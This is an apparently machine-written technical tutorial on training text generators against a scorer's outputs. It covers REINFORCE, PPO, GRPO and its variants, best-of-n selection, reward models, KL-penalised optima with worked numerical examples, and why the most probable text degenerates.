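# Training text generators with a separate model's scores instead of likelihood

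## Likelihood training and training on a score

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and it can write by drawing from those probabilities. Developers normally train one on a large body of human writing, adjusting it to give that writing higher probability. This is called likelihood training. They can also train the model, here called the generator, on scores from a second model, the scorer. The generator writes something, the scorer gives it a number, and developers adjust the generator to make high-scoring text more probable. The score might measure how surprising the text is or how human it looks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version, the score is a prediction of how much people would prefer the text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits this version with the success of ChatGPT. Nearly all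 score-based training starts with a generator that has already been through likelihood training.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprisal

A generator treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the generator again. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

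Take the sentence "The cat sat down", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before it | Minus the natural log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| down | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column gives 0.0002, the probability of the sentence. The right-hand column lists each token's surprisal, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is 0 for a token with probability 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0. Because the log of a product is the sum of the logs, the sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, which is 8.52, or an average of 2.13 per token.

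The cross-entropy loss is this same quantity computed over the training text, and likelihood training changes the model's parameters to reduce it. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the loss as the sum of −log p(word | preceding words) and also give its gradient. The model produces a raw number for each vocabulary entry before it produces probabilities. The gradient with respect to these raw numbers is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. So at "cat", which had probability 0.02, a training step pushes the raw number for "cat" up with strength 0.98 and pushes every other token's number down in proportion to that token's probability. The push is smaller for tokens the model already predicts better, and at "down" it is only 0.60.

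Researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal. For the cat sentence it is about 8.4, roughly as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Ranzato and colleagues give a perplexity of 50 for a good model on one of their data sets and near 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for an untrained one.

Surprisal depends on both the text and the model. A different model would give the same four words a different total, which is why one language model can be used to score text written by another.

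### What likelihood training leaves out

During likelihood training, the generator predicts each word from earlier words that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from words it wrote itself. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias. An early mistake puts the generator in a context unlike anything in its training text, where further mistakes are more likely, so errors accumulate. An earlier method mixed the generator's own words into the training input but kept the human text as the target, and Ranzato and colleagues point out that this target can be wrong once the generator has departed from the human text. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the generator has so far produced "I took a walk", the next target is the fifth word of the human sentence, so the generator is trained to write "walk" again. The method also never marks the generator's own sentence as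 good or bad.

The loss also doesn't reflect how much an error matters. Suppose a training text reads "these tablets are safe for children", and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "suitable", which is harmless, or to "lethal". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) makes this point by contrasting making up facts with choosing the wrong synonym. A real model will make some errors, and the loss does not favour harmless ones over harmful ones. This would hardly matter with unlimited data and a perfect model, because the model would learn that people seldom write "lethal" there.

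Likelihood training also rewards a model for assigning high probability to every document in the collection, including carelessly written ones. Filtering the collection helps. Stiennon and colleagues cut about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries down to 123,169, partly for quality and partly to control length. But likelihood training still treats all the remaining documents as equally worth imitating.

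Some of the problems with likelihood training can be reduced when the text is generated. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable complete text it finds, often improves quality, though Stiennon and colleagues note that such methods can produce repetition and other artefacts. A more serious problem is that probability stops indicating quality once the text is decent. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from generators they had trained on human feedback and selected the summary in each pair to which a likelihood-trained model assigned the higher probability. These selections agreed with human labellers 50% of the time or less, which is no better than chance. Using a larger likelihood-trained model did not reliably help.

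### The score-based loop

Score-based training repeats a cycle. The generator receives a prompt, say a Reddit post to summarise, and samples a complete summary. The scorer takes the post and the summary and returns one number. An update then changes the generator's parameters to make the tokens of a high-scoring summary more probable in that context and those of a low-scoring one less probable. The next cycle uses fresh samples from the updated generator, so the training is called on-policy. In reinforcement learning terms, the generator is the policy, each token is an action and the score is the reward.

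The score can also come from a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on an answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, separates training against such programs from training against a learned judge. The update rule is the same in both cases, and much of the recent work on update rules uses programs as scorers because their scores are clear and take little compute. But the two differ greatly in how far their scores can be trusted.

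In likelihood training, the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so differentiating it gives the direction in which to move them. This doesn't work when training on a score, because the scorer reads sampled tokens, and a token is an index in a list, with no values between "cat" and "dog". A very small change in the parameters slightly changes the probability of "cat", but it almost always leaves the sampled text and its score the same. The score is therefore flat in the parameters almost everywhere and jumps where a sampled token changes. Its derivative is zero or undefined, even if the scorer is a differentiable neural network.

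Ranzato and colleagues tried to avoid this obstacle by feeding the generator a weighted blend of its most probable next words instead of one sampled word, which keeps the computation smooth. The method did about as well as likelihood training on translation (17.77 against 17.74, on a metric described below) and slightly worse on summarisation and image captions.

What works better is to stop differentiating the score of one text and differentiate the average score over all the texts the generator might write. Let p(y) be the probability the generator gives to text y, r(y) the score of that text, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. Then:

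```
J  = Σ p(y) r(y)                              the average score, summed over all texts y
∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)     because ∇p = p ∇log p
∇J = average, over texts y sampled from p, of r(y) ∇log p(y)
```

Only p depends on the parameters, so the gradient can be computed without differentiating the scorer. The sum in the first two lines has far too many terms to compute, since a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 possible twenty-word sentences. The last line rewrites the sum as an average, which can be estimated from a handful of samples. This is the policy-gradient estimate, and the algorithm that uses it in its basic form is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

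The term ∇log p(y) is the step that likelihood training would take if y were in the training set. So REINFORCE amounts to likelihood training on the generator's own output, with each text weighted by its score. A negative weight lowers the text's probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, writes supervised and reinforcement learning methods as one formula. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient that multiplies each gradient. In supervised training, people selected the text and every coefficient is 1.

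Since log p(y) is a sum over tokens, every token in a text receives the same coefficient. A summary with six good clauses and one invented fact gets a single score, and the update applies that score to all seven clauses. It takes averaging over many samples to tell which part was responsible for the score.

### Baselines

The REINFORCE gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a scorer returns 101 for one text and 103 for another. Unmodified REINFORCE pushes the probability of both texts up strongly, and only slightly more for the second, even though the useful information is that the second is better. Subtracting 102 from each score first gives −1 and +1, so the update lowers the probability of the first text and raises that of the second.

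The number subtracted from the score is called the baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. Subtracting a constant b does not bias the gradient estimate, because the extra term has an expected value of zero. Since the probabilities always sum to 1, Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y) = b ∇1 = 0. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled text, so b can vary by prompt, and ideally it is close to the expected score for that prompt.

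There are several ways to get such a number. Ranzato and colleagues fitted a small linear regression that predicted the final score from the generator's internal state. Lambert describes the leave-one-out baseline, which samples several texts for the same prompt and compares each text's score with the average score of the others. A third option, standard in the method of the next few paragraphs, is a value function, a second network that makes a new prediction of the final score at each token. In Lambert's example, a text ends up with a score of 0.73. The value function predicts 0.45 at the start and approaches 0.73 by the end, so in the simplest version of the calculation the first token has an advantage of 0.28 and the last has none. A value function therefore gives different tokens different credit, but it requires training another network. Stiennon and colleagues used one as large as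 the generator.

### Clipping the update: PPO

Sampling long texts is slow, so one may want to take several update steps on each batch. But the estimate above assumes that the current generator produced the batch, which is no longer true after the first step. Multiplying each term by the ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current generator divided by its probability when it was sampled, corrects for this. However, nothing limits the ratio, so the updates can keep increasing it for a token with a positive advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that without some constraint the updates become far too large.

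Their algorithm, PPO, maximises the smaller of two quantities for each token: ρA, where ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled and A is its advantage, and the same product with ρ restricted to the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. They suggest ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the generator sampled it. If its advantage is positive, updates can raise its probability as far as 0.12, beyond which the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the token contributes no gradient below 0.08. If a token with a positive advantage has instead fallen to 0.05, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, taking the smaller quantity preserves the gradient that raises its probability again. Lambert's case-by-case account shows that clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved in the direction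 favoured by the advantage by more than the allowed amount.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best penalty-based alternative 0.74, and the version with no constraint −0.39, which is worse than random. The comparison used tiny networks (two layers of 64 units) and no text, so it is better evidence that some constraint is necessary than that clipping is the best one for language models. Text generators are typically also trained with a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for drifting from a frozen copy of itself made before score-based training.

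### Comparison within a group: GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the value function. GRPO samples a group of texts for the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each text's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a text gets the resulting value as its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term.

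Suppose four answers to one question score 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, and the differences from it are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares sum to 14, so the variance is 14/4 = 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.87. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. (Some software divides the 14 by 3 instead of 4, which shrinks all the advantages by the same factor.) The update makes the tokens of the fourth answer more probable and those of the first two less probable. It leaves the third alone, although that answer scored higher than two of the others. Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 would not change the advantages. If all four answers had scored 3, every difference would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

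GRPO's group mean is close to the leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other answers' scores. For the fourth answer, the other scores average 2, so the difference is 4 instead of GRPO's 3. According to Lambert, with K samples the leave-one-out advantage is K/(K−1) times the difference from the group mean, so the two differ only by a constant factor.

The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update per batch. With a single update, the ratio ρ is still 1 when the gradient is computed, so by that description the clipping inherited from PPO had no effect. GRPO's practical advantage was that it used less memory, since it didn't have to store and train a second network.

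The two divisions in GRPO, by standard deviation and by length, have drawn more criticism than any other part of it. The objective averages over the tokens of each text, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a source of length bias. A bad answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized by 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages each token of a long bad answer less. The paper suggests that this may account for part of the steady growth in answer length that DeepSeek observed in a later reasoning model. It also finds the division by length in popular open-source implementations of PPO.

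Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the balance between prompts by giving extra weight to those the generator nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Suppose the scorer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the generator is right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every difference. If it is right one time in sixteen, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division multiplies every difference by about 4. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes an exact version of this effect. With large groups, and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which rises steeply near 0 and 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, and another, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer got the same score.

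It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested the variants by training a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on grade-school arithmetic problems. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO, but two runs of the same method differ by about as much. A short run on a small model is a weak test of a bias that builds up over time, so the derivations still seem to me the stronger evidence.

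### Best-of-n: selection without training

A scorer can improve output without changing the generator's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n texts for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In the group above, that is the answer that scored 6.

Even a modest n makes a high-scoring text likely. A single sample has, by definition, a 10% chance of falling in the top tenth of what the generator writes for a prompt, as ranked by the scorer. With sixteen samples, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But selection then requires generating sixteen texts for every answer, for as long as the system is in use, whereas training is done once. Selection also can only return a text that the generator produces within n attempts.

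An intermediate approach is to select some of the generator's outputs and train on them with the ordinary likelihood loss. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of this, both of which keep only answers that reached the correct result. The first version samples all its answers from the initial generator, while the second samples them from the current one. The two performed comparably early in training, but the second did much better later, as expected, since a generator's old samples resemble its current output less the more it changes.

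### From hand-written metrics to learned scorers

The first scores researchers used to train text generators this way were existing formulas for grading translations and summaries against a human reference. BLEU measures how many of the generated text's word sequences, up to four words long, also appear in the reference, and lowers the score if the text is too short. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the generated text. Both are crude. If the reference is "The cat sat down", "The cat sat up" contains two of its three word pairs, "The cat lay down" contains one, and "A kitten took a seat" contains none.

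Ranzato and colleagues, then at Facebook, wanted to train on these metrics directly because they reasonably believed that a system should be trained on whatever it will be graded on. When they started from a random generator, plain REINFORCE did not converge in a reasonable time, because a random string of words almost never earns a score useful for training. Their solution, MIXER, starts with ordinary likelihood training. It then keeps the likelihood loss for most of each sentence and applies REINFORCE only to the last two or three words, then to the last four to six, and so on back to the beginning. Modern practice still starts with likelihood training but drops this gradual extension, which a generator that already writes fluently does not need.

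MIXER beat likelihood training on all three tasks tested when both wrote greedily, taking the most probable word each time. ROUGE-2 on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. However, these metrics also served as the reward in training, and such gains may not carry over to other rough measures of quality. In the same work, a headline generator trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, lower than the 8.16 scored by the likelihood-trained generator, which had optimised neither metric.

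Over the next few years, researchers mostly kept the metrics and improved the estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey, lists an actor-critic method, which trains a value function alongside the generator, among the successors of MIXER. Another successor used the score of the generator's own test-time output as the baseline.

The bigger change was to replace the metric with a trained model. O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, trained image captioners against neural networks that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. One of these, InferSent, was trained first on sentence pairs labelled for logical relation and then on pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. It stayed frozen while the captioner trained, and it scored each caption by estimating its similarity to the human one. A paraphrase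 such as the kitten sentence could now be rewarded. The resulting captioner outscored one trained on BLEU by 6.97 points on one measure of similarity in meaning and by 10.48 on another. Both measures, like the reward, compare numerical representations of language, so the result has some of the same circularity as MIXER's. O'Neill and Bollegala ruled out the stronger language models of the day because they required too much computation, typically having more parameters than the whole captioning system.

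A similarity model still needs a human reference for every prompt. Stiennon and colleagues removed this need by using a reward model, a scorer trained on human comparisons between pairs of texts, and they used best-of-n to test it against ROUGE. Best-of-n suits this test because the generator stays fixed and only the scorer varies. As n grew, human judgments of the summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than judgments of those picked by the reward models.

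## The distribution each objective aims at

Suppose the generator could represent any distribution over texts and training continued until the objective reached its maximum. Likelihood training would then produce a generator that writes as people write. Training on a score would produce one that always writes the same top-scoring text, and adding a KL penalty would give something in between. As before, p(y) is the generator's probability of producing text y, and r(y) is the text's score. The results below hold for each prompt separately.

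### Likelihood training

The KL divergence of a distribution b from a distribution a is:

```
KL(a‖b) = Σ a(y) log( a(y) / b(y) )
```

The KL divergence KL(a‖b) is the average of log(a(x)/b(x)) over texts x sampled from a. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping a and b usually changes the value, because the average is then over texts sampled from b. When a generator is compared with a target distribution, forward KL averages over the target's texts and reverse KL averages over the generator's.

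Let h be the distribution of human text. The forward KL from h to the generator splits into two parts:

```
KL(h‖p) = Σ h(y) log h(y) − Σ h(y) log p(y)
```

The first sum does not depend on the generator. The second, including its minus sign, is the average surprisal of human text under the generator, which is the loss in likelihood training. Minimising that loss is therefore the same as minimising forward KL, as Pang and He note in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020). The optimum is p = h, so if 3% of human summaries contain an invented fact, 3% of the ideal generator's summaries will too.

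The loss measures fit to a finite training set, and a generator that matched that set exactly would only reproduce it. Human writing in general is the target only to the extent that the generator generalises from that set.

### A score alone

The average score Σ p(y) r(y) cannot exceed the highest score of any text, and it reaches that value only if the generator always writes the highest-scoring text. If three candidate texts score 1, 2 and 3, any probability on the first two lowers the average, so the optimum writes the third text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that the optimum would be a single text even if the scorer captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text.

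Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where one might want only a single best output, because it also indicates how uncertain the generator is and because a model's single most probable output is often poor. The first reason seems stronger to me, since the second concerns the most probable text under an ordinary model, which need not be the text with the highest score.

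When several outputs tie for the highest score, maximising the average score does not determine a single best distribution. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a generator that repeats one correct answer and one that spreads its output over all the correct answers both average 1, so the objective favours neither.

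### A score with a KL penalty

The penalised objective subtracts β times the generator's KL divergence from the reference model, p_ref. Writing out that divergence puts everything inside one average over the generator's own texts:

```
J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p_ref)
  = Σ p(y) [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / p_ref(y) ) ]
```

To find the optimum, first rewrite r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) and combine the logs:

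```
J = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )
```

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not sum to 1 over all texts. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution p*:

```
Z     = Σ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)
p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

Replacing the square brackets with Z p*(y) and moving Z out of the sum gives:

```
J = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)
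```

Since Z does not depend on the generator, maximising J means minimising KL(p‖p*), which is zero only at p = p*. The unique optimum is therefore the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman notes that the last line also covers a generator too limited to reach p*, whose optimum is the distribution with the smallest KL(p‖p*) among those it can represent.

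Suppose the reference model writes texts A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the texts score 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score gives 1.63, 2.22 and 2.01, which sum to Z = 5.86. The table gives the optimum for several values of β.

| | A (score 1) | B (score 2) | C (score 3) | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
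| β = 4 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 1.62 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 2.06 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 |

One can check the optimum by subtracting the penalty β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) from each text's score. At β = 1 the result is 1.77 for all three texts, so no text has an advantage over another and the expected update is zero.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare texts in pairs, which removes Z:

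```
log( p*(y1) / p*(y2) ) = log( p_ref(y1) / p_ref(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β
```

Two texts with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, whatever β is. If the scores differ, β determines how large a gap in score outweighs a given gap in reference probability. Text C scores 2 more than text A but is six times less probable under the reference model, so the two are equally probable at β = 2/log 6, or about 1.12, and C is more probable at any smaller β. Only the ratio of score to β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

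As β grows without limit, exp(r(y)/β) approaches 1 for every text and the optimum approaches the reference model. As β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its top-scoring texts. Texts that tie for the top score keep their reference proportions, so even an arbitrarily small penalty determines how probability is divided among them, which the score alone does not. With a pass/fail scorer, the limit as β approaches 0 is the distribution obtained by sampling from the reference model and discarding every failure, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

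The effect of a given β can depend greatly on the reference model. By Dymetman's formula for pass/fail scores, an optimum that passes 90% of the time requires β = 0.228 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.455 if it passes half the time. If the reference model already passes 90% of the time, β must be infinite.

The formula also gives some probability to every text that the reference model can write, but that probability can be too small to matter in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two texts that are equally probable under the reference model and whose scores differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, the higher-scoring text is more than 10^43 times as probable at the optimum, so no one would ever see the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a generator trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse onto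 a few outputs because every text keeps some probability. This is mathematically correct, but the guarantee can be worthless in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately states that the penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse and works only if developers tune it carefully.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p* has the form of Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In Korbak and colleagues' interpretation, the possibilities are texts, the prior is the reference model, and exp(r(y)/β) represents the evidence.

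Suppose the score is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and p* is the distribution of the reference model's text given that it is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes one text with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the first is inoffensive with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each text gives 0.08 and 0.18. Their sum, 0.26, is Z, the probability that a text from the reference model is inoffensive. Dividing each product by Z gives the texts' probabilities under p*, 0.31 and 0.69.

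A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = ½, exp(r(y)/β) is the square of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if two independent judges had both passed it. The second text's probability then rises to 0.95. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong penalty as a modest update.

This interpretation is exact only when the score is a log probability, which must be negative or zero. Any score with an upper limit can be shifted into that range, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves p* unchanged. But whether exp(r(y)) is then the probability of anything meaningful depends on how developers built the scorer.

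*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) identifies the proof with the existing one behind variational inference, a method that approximates a Bayesian result by searching for the closest distribution within some family. Korbak and colleagues add a way to divide the work into two steps, choosing a target distribution and then approximating it by training or sampling. Filtering the reference model's output and training a generator on a pass/fail score are two ways of approximating much the same target. A disappointing result can therefore come from a poor approximation or from the wrong target. An erroneous score makes the target wrong, and better training then only brings the generator closer to it.

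Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising the score without a divergence term degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. The equivalence does not favour either description, since both have the same optimum and, up to a constant factor, the same gradient. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why the average score in experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. It also gives little guidance on choosing settings.

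### When the direction of KL matters

Likelihood training minimises the forward KL divergence to human text, and penalised training minimises the reverse KL divergence to p*. Each divergence is zero only when the generator matches its target, so the choice between forward and reverse KL affects the optimum only if the generator cannot match its target.

Suppose the target continues "I'd like a cup of" with "tea" 49% of the time, "coffee" 49% and "gravel" 2%. Suppose also that the generator can only be uniform, giving each word a probability of one third, or concentrated, giving "tea" 96% and the other two words 2% each. The table shows each word's contribution to each divergence, using natural logs.

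| | tea | gravel | coffee | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL, uniform | 0.189 | −0.056 | 0.189 | 0.32 |
| Forward KL, concentrated | −0.330 | 0 | 1.567 | 1.24 |
| Reverse KL, uniform | −0.128 | 0.938 | −0.128 | 0.68 |
| Reverse KL, concentrated | 0.646 | 0 | −0.064 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform generator, even though it writes "gravel" a third of the time. The concentrated generator has a higher forward KL because it almost never writes "coffee", which makes up nearly half of the target's text. Reverse KL averages over the generator's own text instead, and it is lower for the concentrated generator. Writing "gravel" so often adds a lot to the uniform generator's reverse KL, whereas leaving out "coffee" adds almost nothing to the concentrated generator's.

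Forward KL is infinite if the generator gives zero probability to any text the target can produce, whereas omitting that text adds nothing to reverse KL (*TMPO*, 2026). Reverse KL is infinite if the generator can produce text that the target cannot. For pass/fail scores, Dymetman points out that an ordinary language model gives every text some probability, including failing texts, so its reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite and cannot serve as a training loss. Forward KL to the filtered model is finite and can be minimised by sampling answers from the reference model, keeping the correct ones and training on them with the likelihood loss.

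Pang and He, whose training method GOLD is covered in the next section, describe the difference in terms of recall and precision. Likelihood training favours recall, which requires the generator to cover everything people write, whereas readers judge precision, which requires everything it writes to be good. When the generator cannot achieve both, likelihood training leads it to give substantial probability to poor text as well as good.

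This reading applies only when the generator can't match the target. If the generator above could take any three probabilities, both divergences would be lowest at 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. GX-Chen and colleagues show the same in a small simulation with a two-peaked target. A bell curve, which has only one peak, settled on one of the target's peaks under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. A generator with a separate probability for each outcome came close to the target under both divergences.

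Researchers disagree about which case describes a large language model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat these models as flexible enough that the distinction matters little. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple pass/fail tests, no standard language model can match the filtered model. Matching it is hard partly because the generator writes from left to right, so its probabilities for the first token must already reflect how likely each choice is to end in a pass.

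Dymetman illustrates the problem with a generator that writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The generator chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. With β = 0.2, penalised training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which require only copying the previous token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Among generators with the same limitation, the one with the lowest forward KL to the filtered model produced more varied sequences but passed only about 39% of the time.

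A real language model sees all the earlier tokens, so it does not have this limitation. But when Dymetman let the generator see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, training from the reference model still collapsed at small β. A generator may therefore fail to reach the optimum even when it can represent it. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided the collapse.

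Developers sometimes choose a KL direction for its effect on an imperfect generator. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second generator to produce bad outputs, so that they can make the first generator less likely to produce them. They train the second generator with forward KL so that it finds as many kinds of bad output as possible.

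Reversing the KL penalty is a different change from reversing the divergence to the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing KL(p‖p_ref) with KL(p_ref‖p) in the penalised objective changes the optimum to β p_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For texts A, B and C at β = 1, this gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, where the usual penalty gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The reversed penalty puts more probability on C, the top-scoring text, in this example, even though forward KL has a reputation for spreading probability widely.

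The target distribution can matter more than the direction of the KL divergence, as in the case of forgetting. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning preserves a model's old abilities better than likelihood training on new data does. He notes that one might expect the opposite, since forward KL favours coverage, but he credits reverse KL with shifting the generator towards the new behaviour without disturbing the old. I think a simpler explanation is that the two methods have different targets. The new data may contain nothing that exercises the old abilities, so covering it does not protect them. The target of penalised training is the reference model reweighted by score, which still includes those abilities.

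## Rewarding text that a second language model finds likely or surprising

The simplest scorer is an ordinary language model trained only to maximize likelihood. Its score for a generated text y is log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it assigns to y. This is negative surprisal, so less surprising text scores higher. The scorer needs no human ratings or reference text, and any published language model can serve as one.

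### The optimum with and without an entropy term

A generator trained on any score alone does best by always writing the highest-scoring text, which here is the one the scorer finds most probable. Suppose there are only three possible texts and the scorer gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the score is the log probability, a generator with these same probabilities averages −1.03, while one that always writes the first text averages log 0.5, or −0.69, which is higher. Training will therefore move even a generator that already matches the scorer away from it.

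Adding the generator's entropy to the objective changes this. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the average surprisal of the generator's text under its own probabilities. It is 0 for a generator that always writes the same text and highest for one that gives every text the same probability. With weight α on the entropy, the objective is:

```
J = Σ p(y) log q(y) + α H(p)
  = −α Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y)^(1/α) )
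```

The second line has the same form as the objective with a KL penalty, so the same argument gives the optimum, q(y)^(1/α) rescaled to sum to 1. At α = 1, J equals −KL(p‖q), so maximising it minimises reverse KL to the scorer, and the optimum is the scorer's own distribution. At α = ½, the optimum is proportional to the squares of the scorer's probabilities, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 and rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

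| Entropy weight α | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

A weight of 1 turns the scorer into a teacher for the generator to imitate, which is a training method in its own right.

A KL penalty has a different effect. Putting log q(y) in place of r(y) in the earlier formula for the optimum gives:

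```
p*(y) = p_ref(y) q(y)^(1/β) / Z
```

A text is now likely only if it has a reasonable probability under both the reference model and the scorer. If the reference model gives the three texts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.34, 0.31 and 0.34. At β = 0.1 the first text has 99% of the probability, because its advantage under the scorer is raised to the tenth power. If the reference model and the scorer are the same model, β = 1 gives q², the α = ½ row of the table. The penalty therefore slows the drift towards the scorer's most probable text, but no finite β recovers the distribution the two models share.

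### Why the most probable text is often empty or repetitive

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that the most probable text under GPT-2, a leading language model at the time, was not good text. They had the model continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Beam search with 32 candidates produced a sentence that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more candidates, which brings the search closer to the most probable text, the model stopped immediately after the prompt.

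Stopping early keeps the probability of the text high, because each further token multiplies it by a number below 1. A twenty-token answer with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the model assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to ending immediately, the empty answer is far more probable than the twenty-token one.

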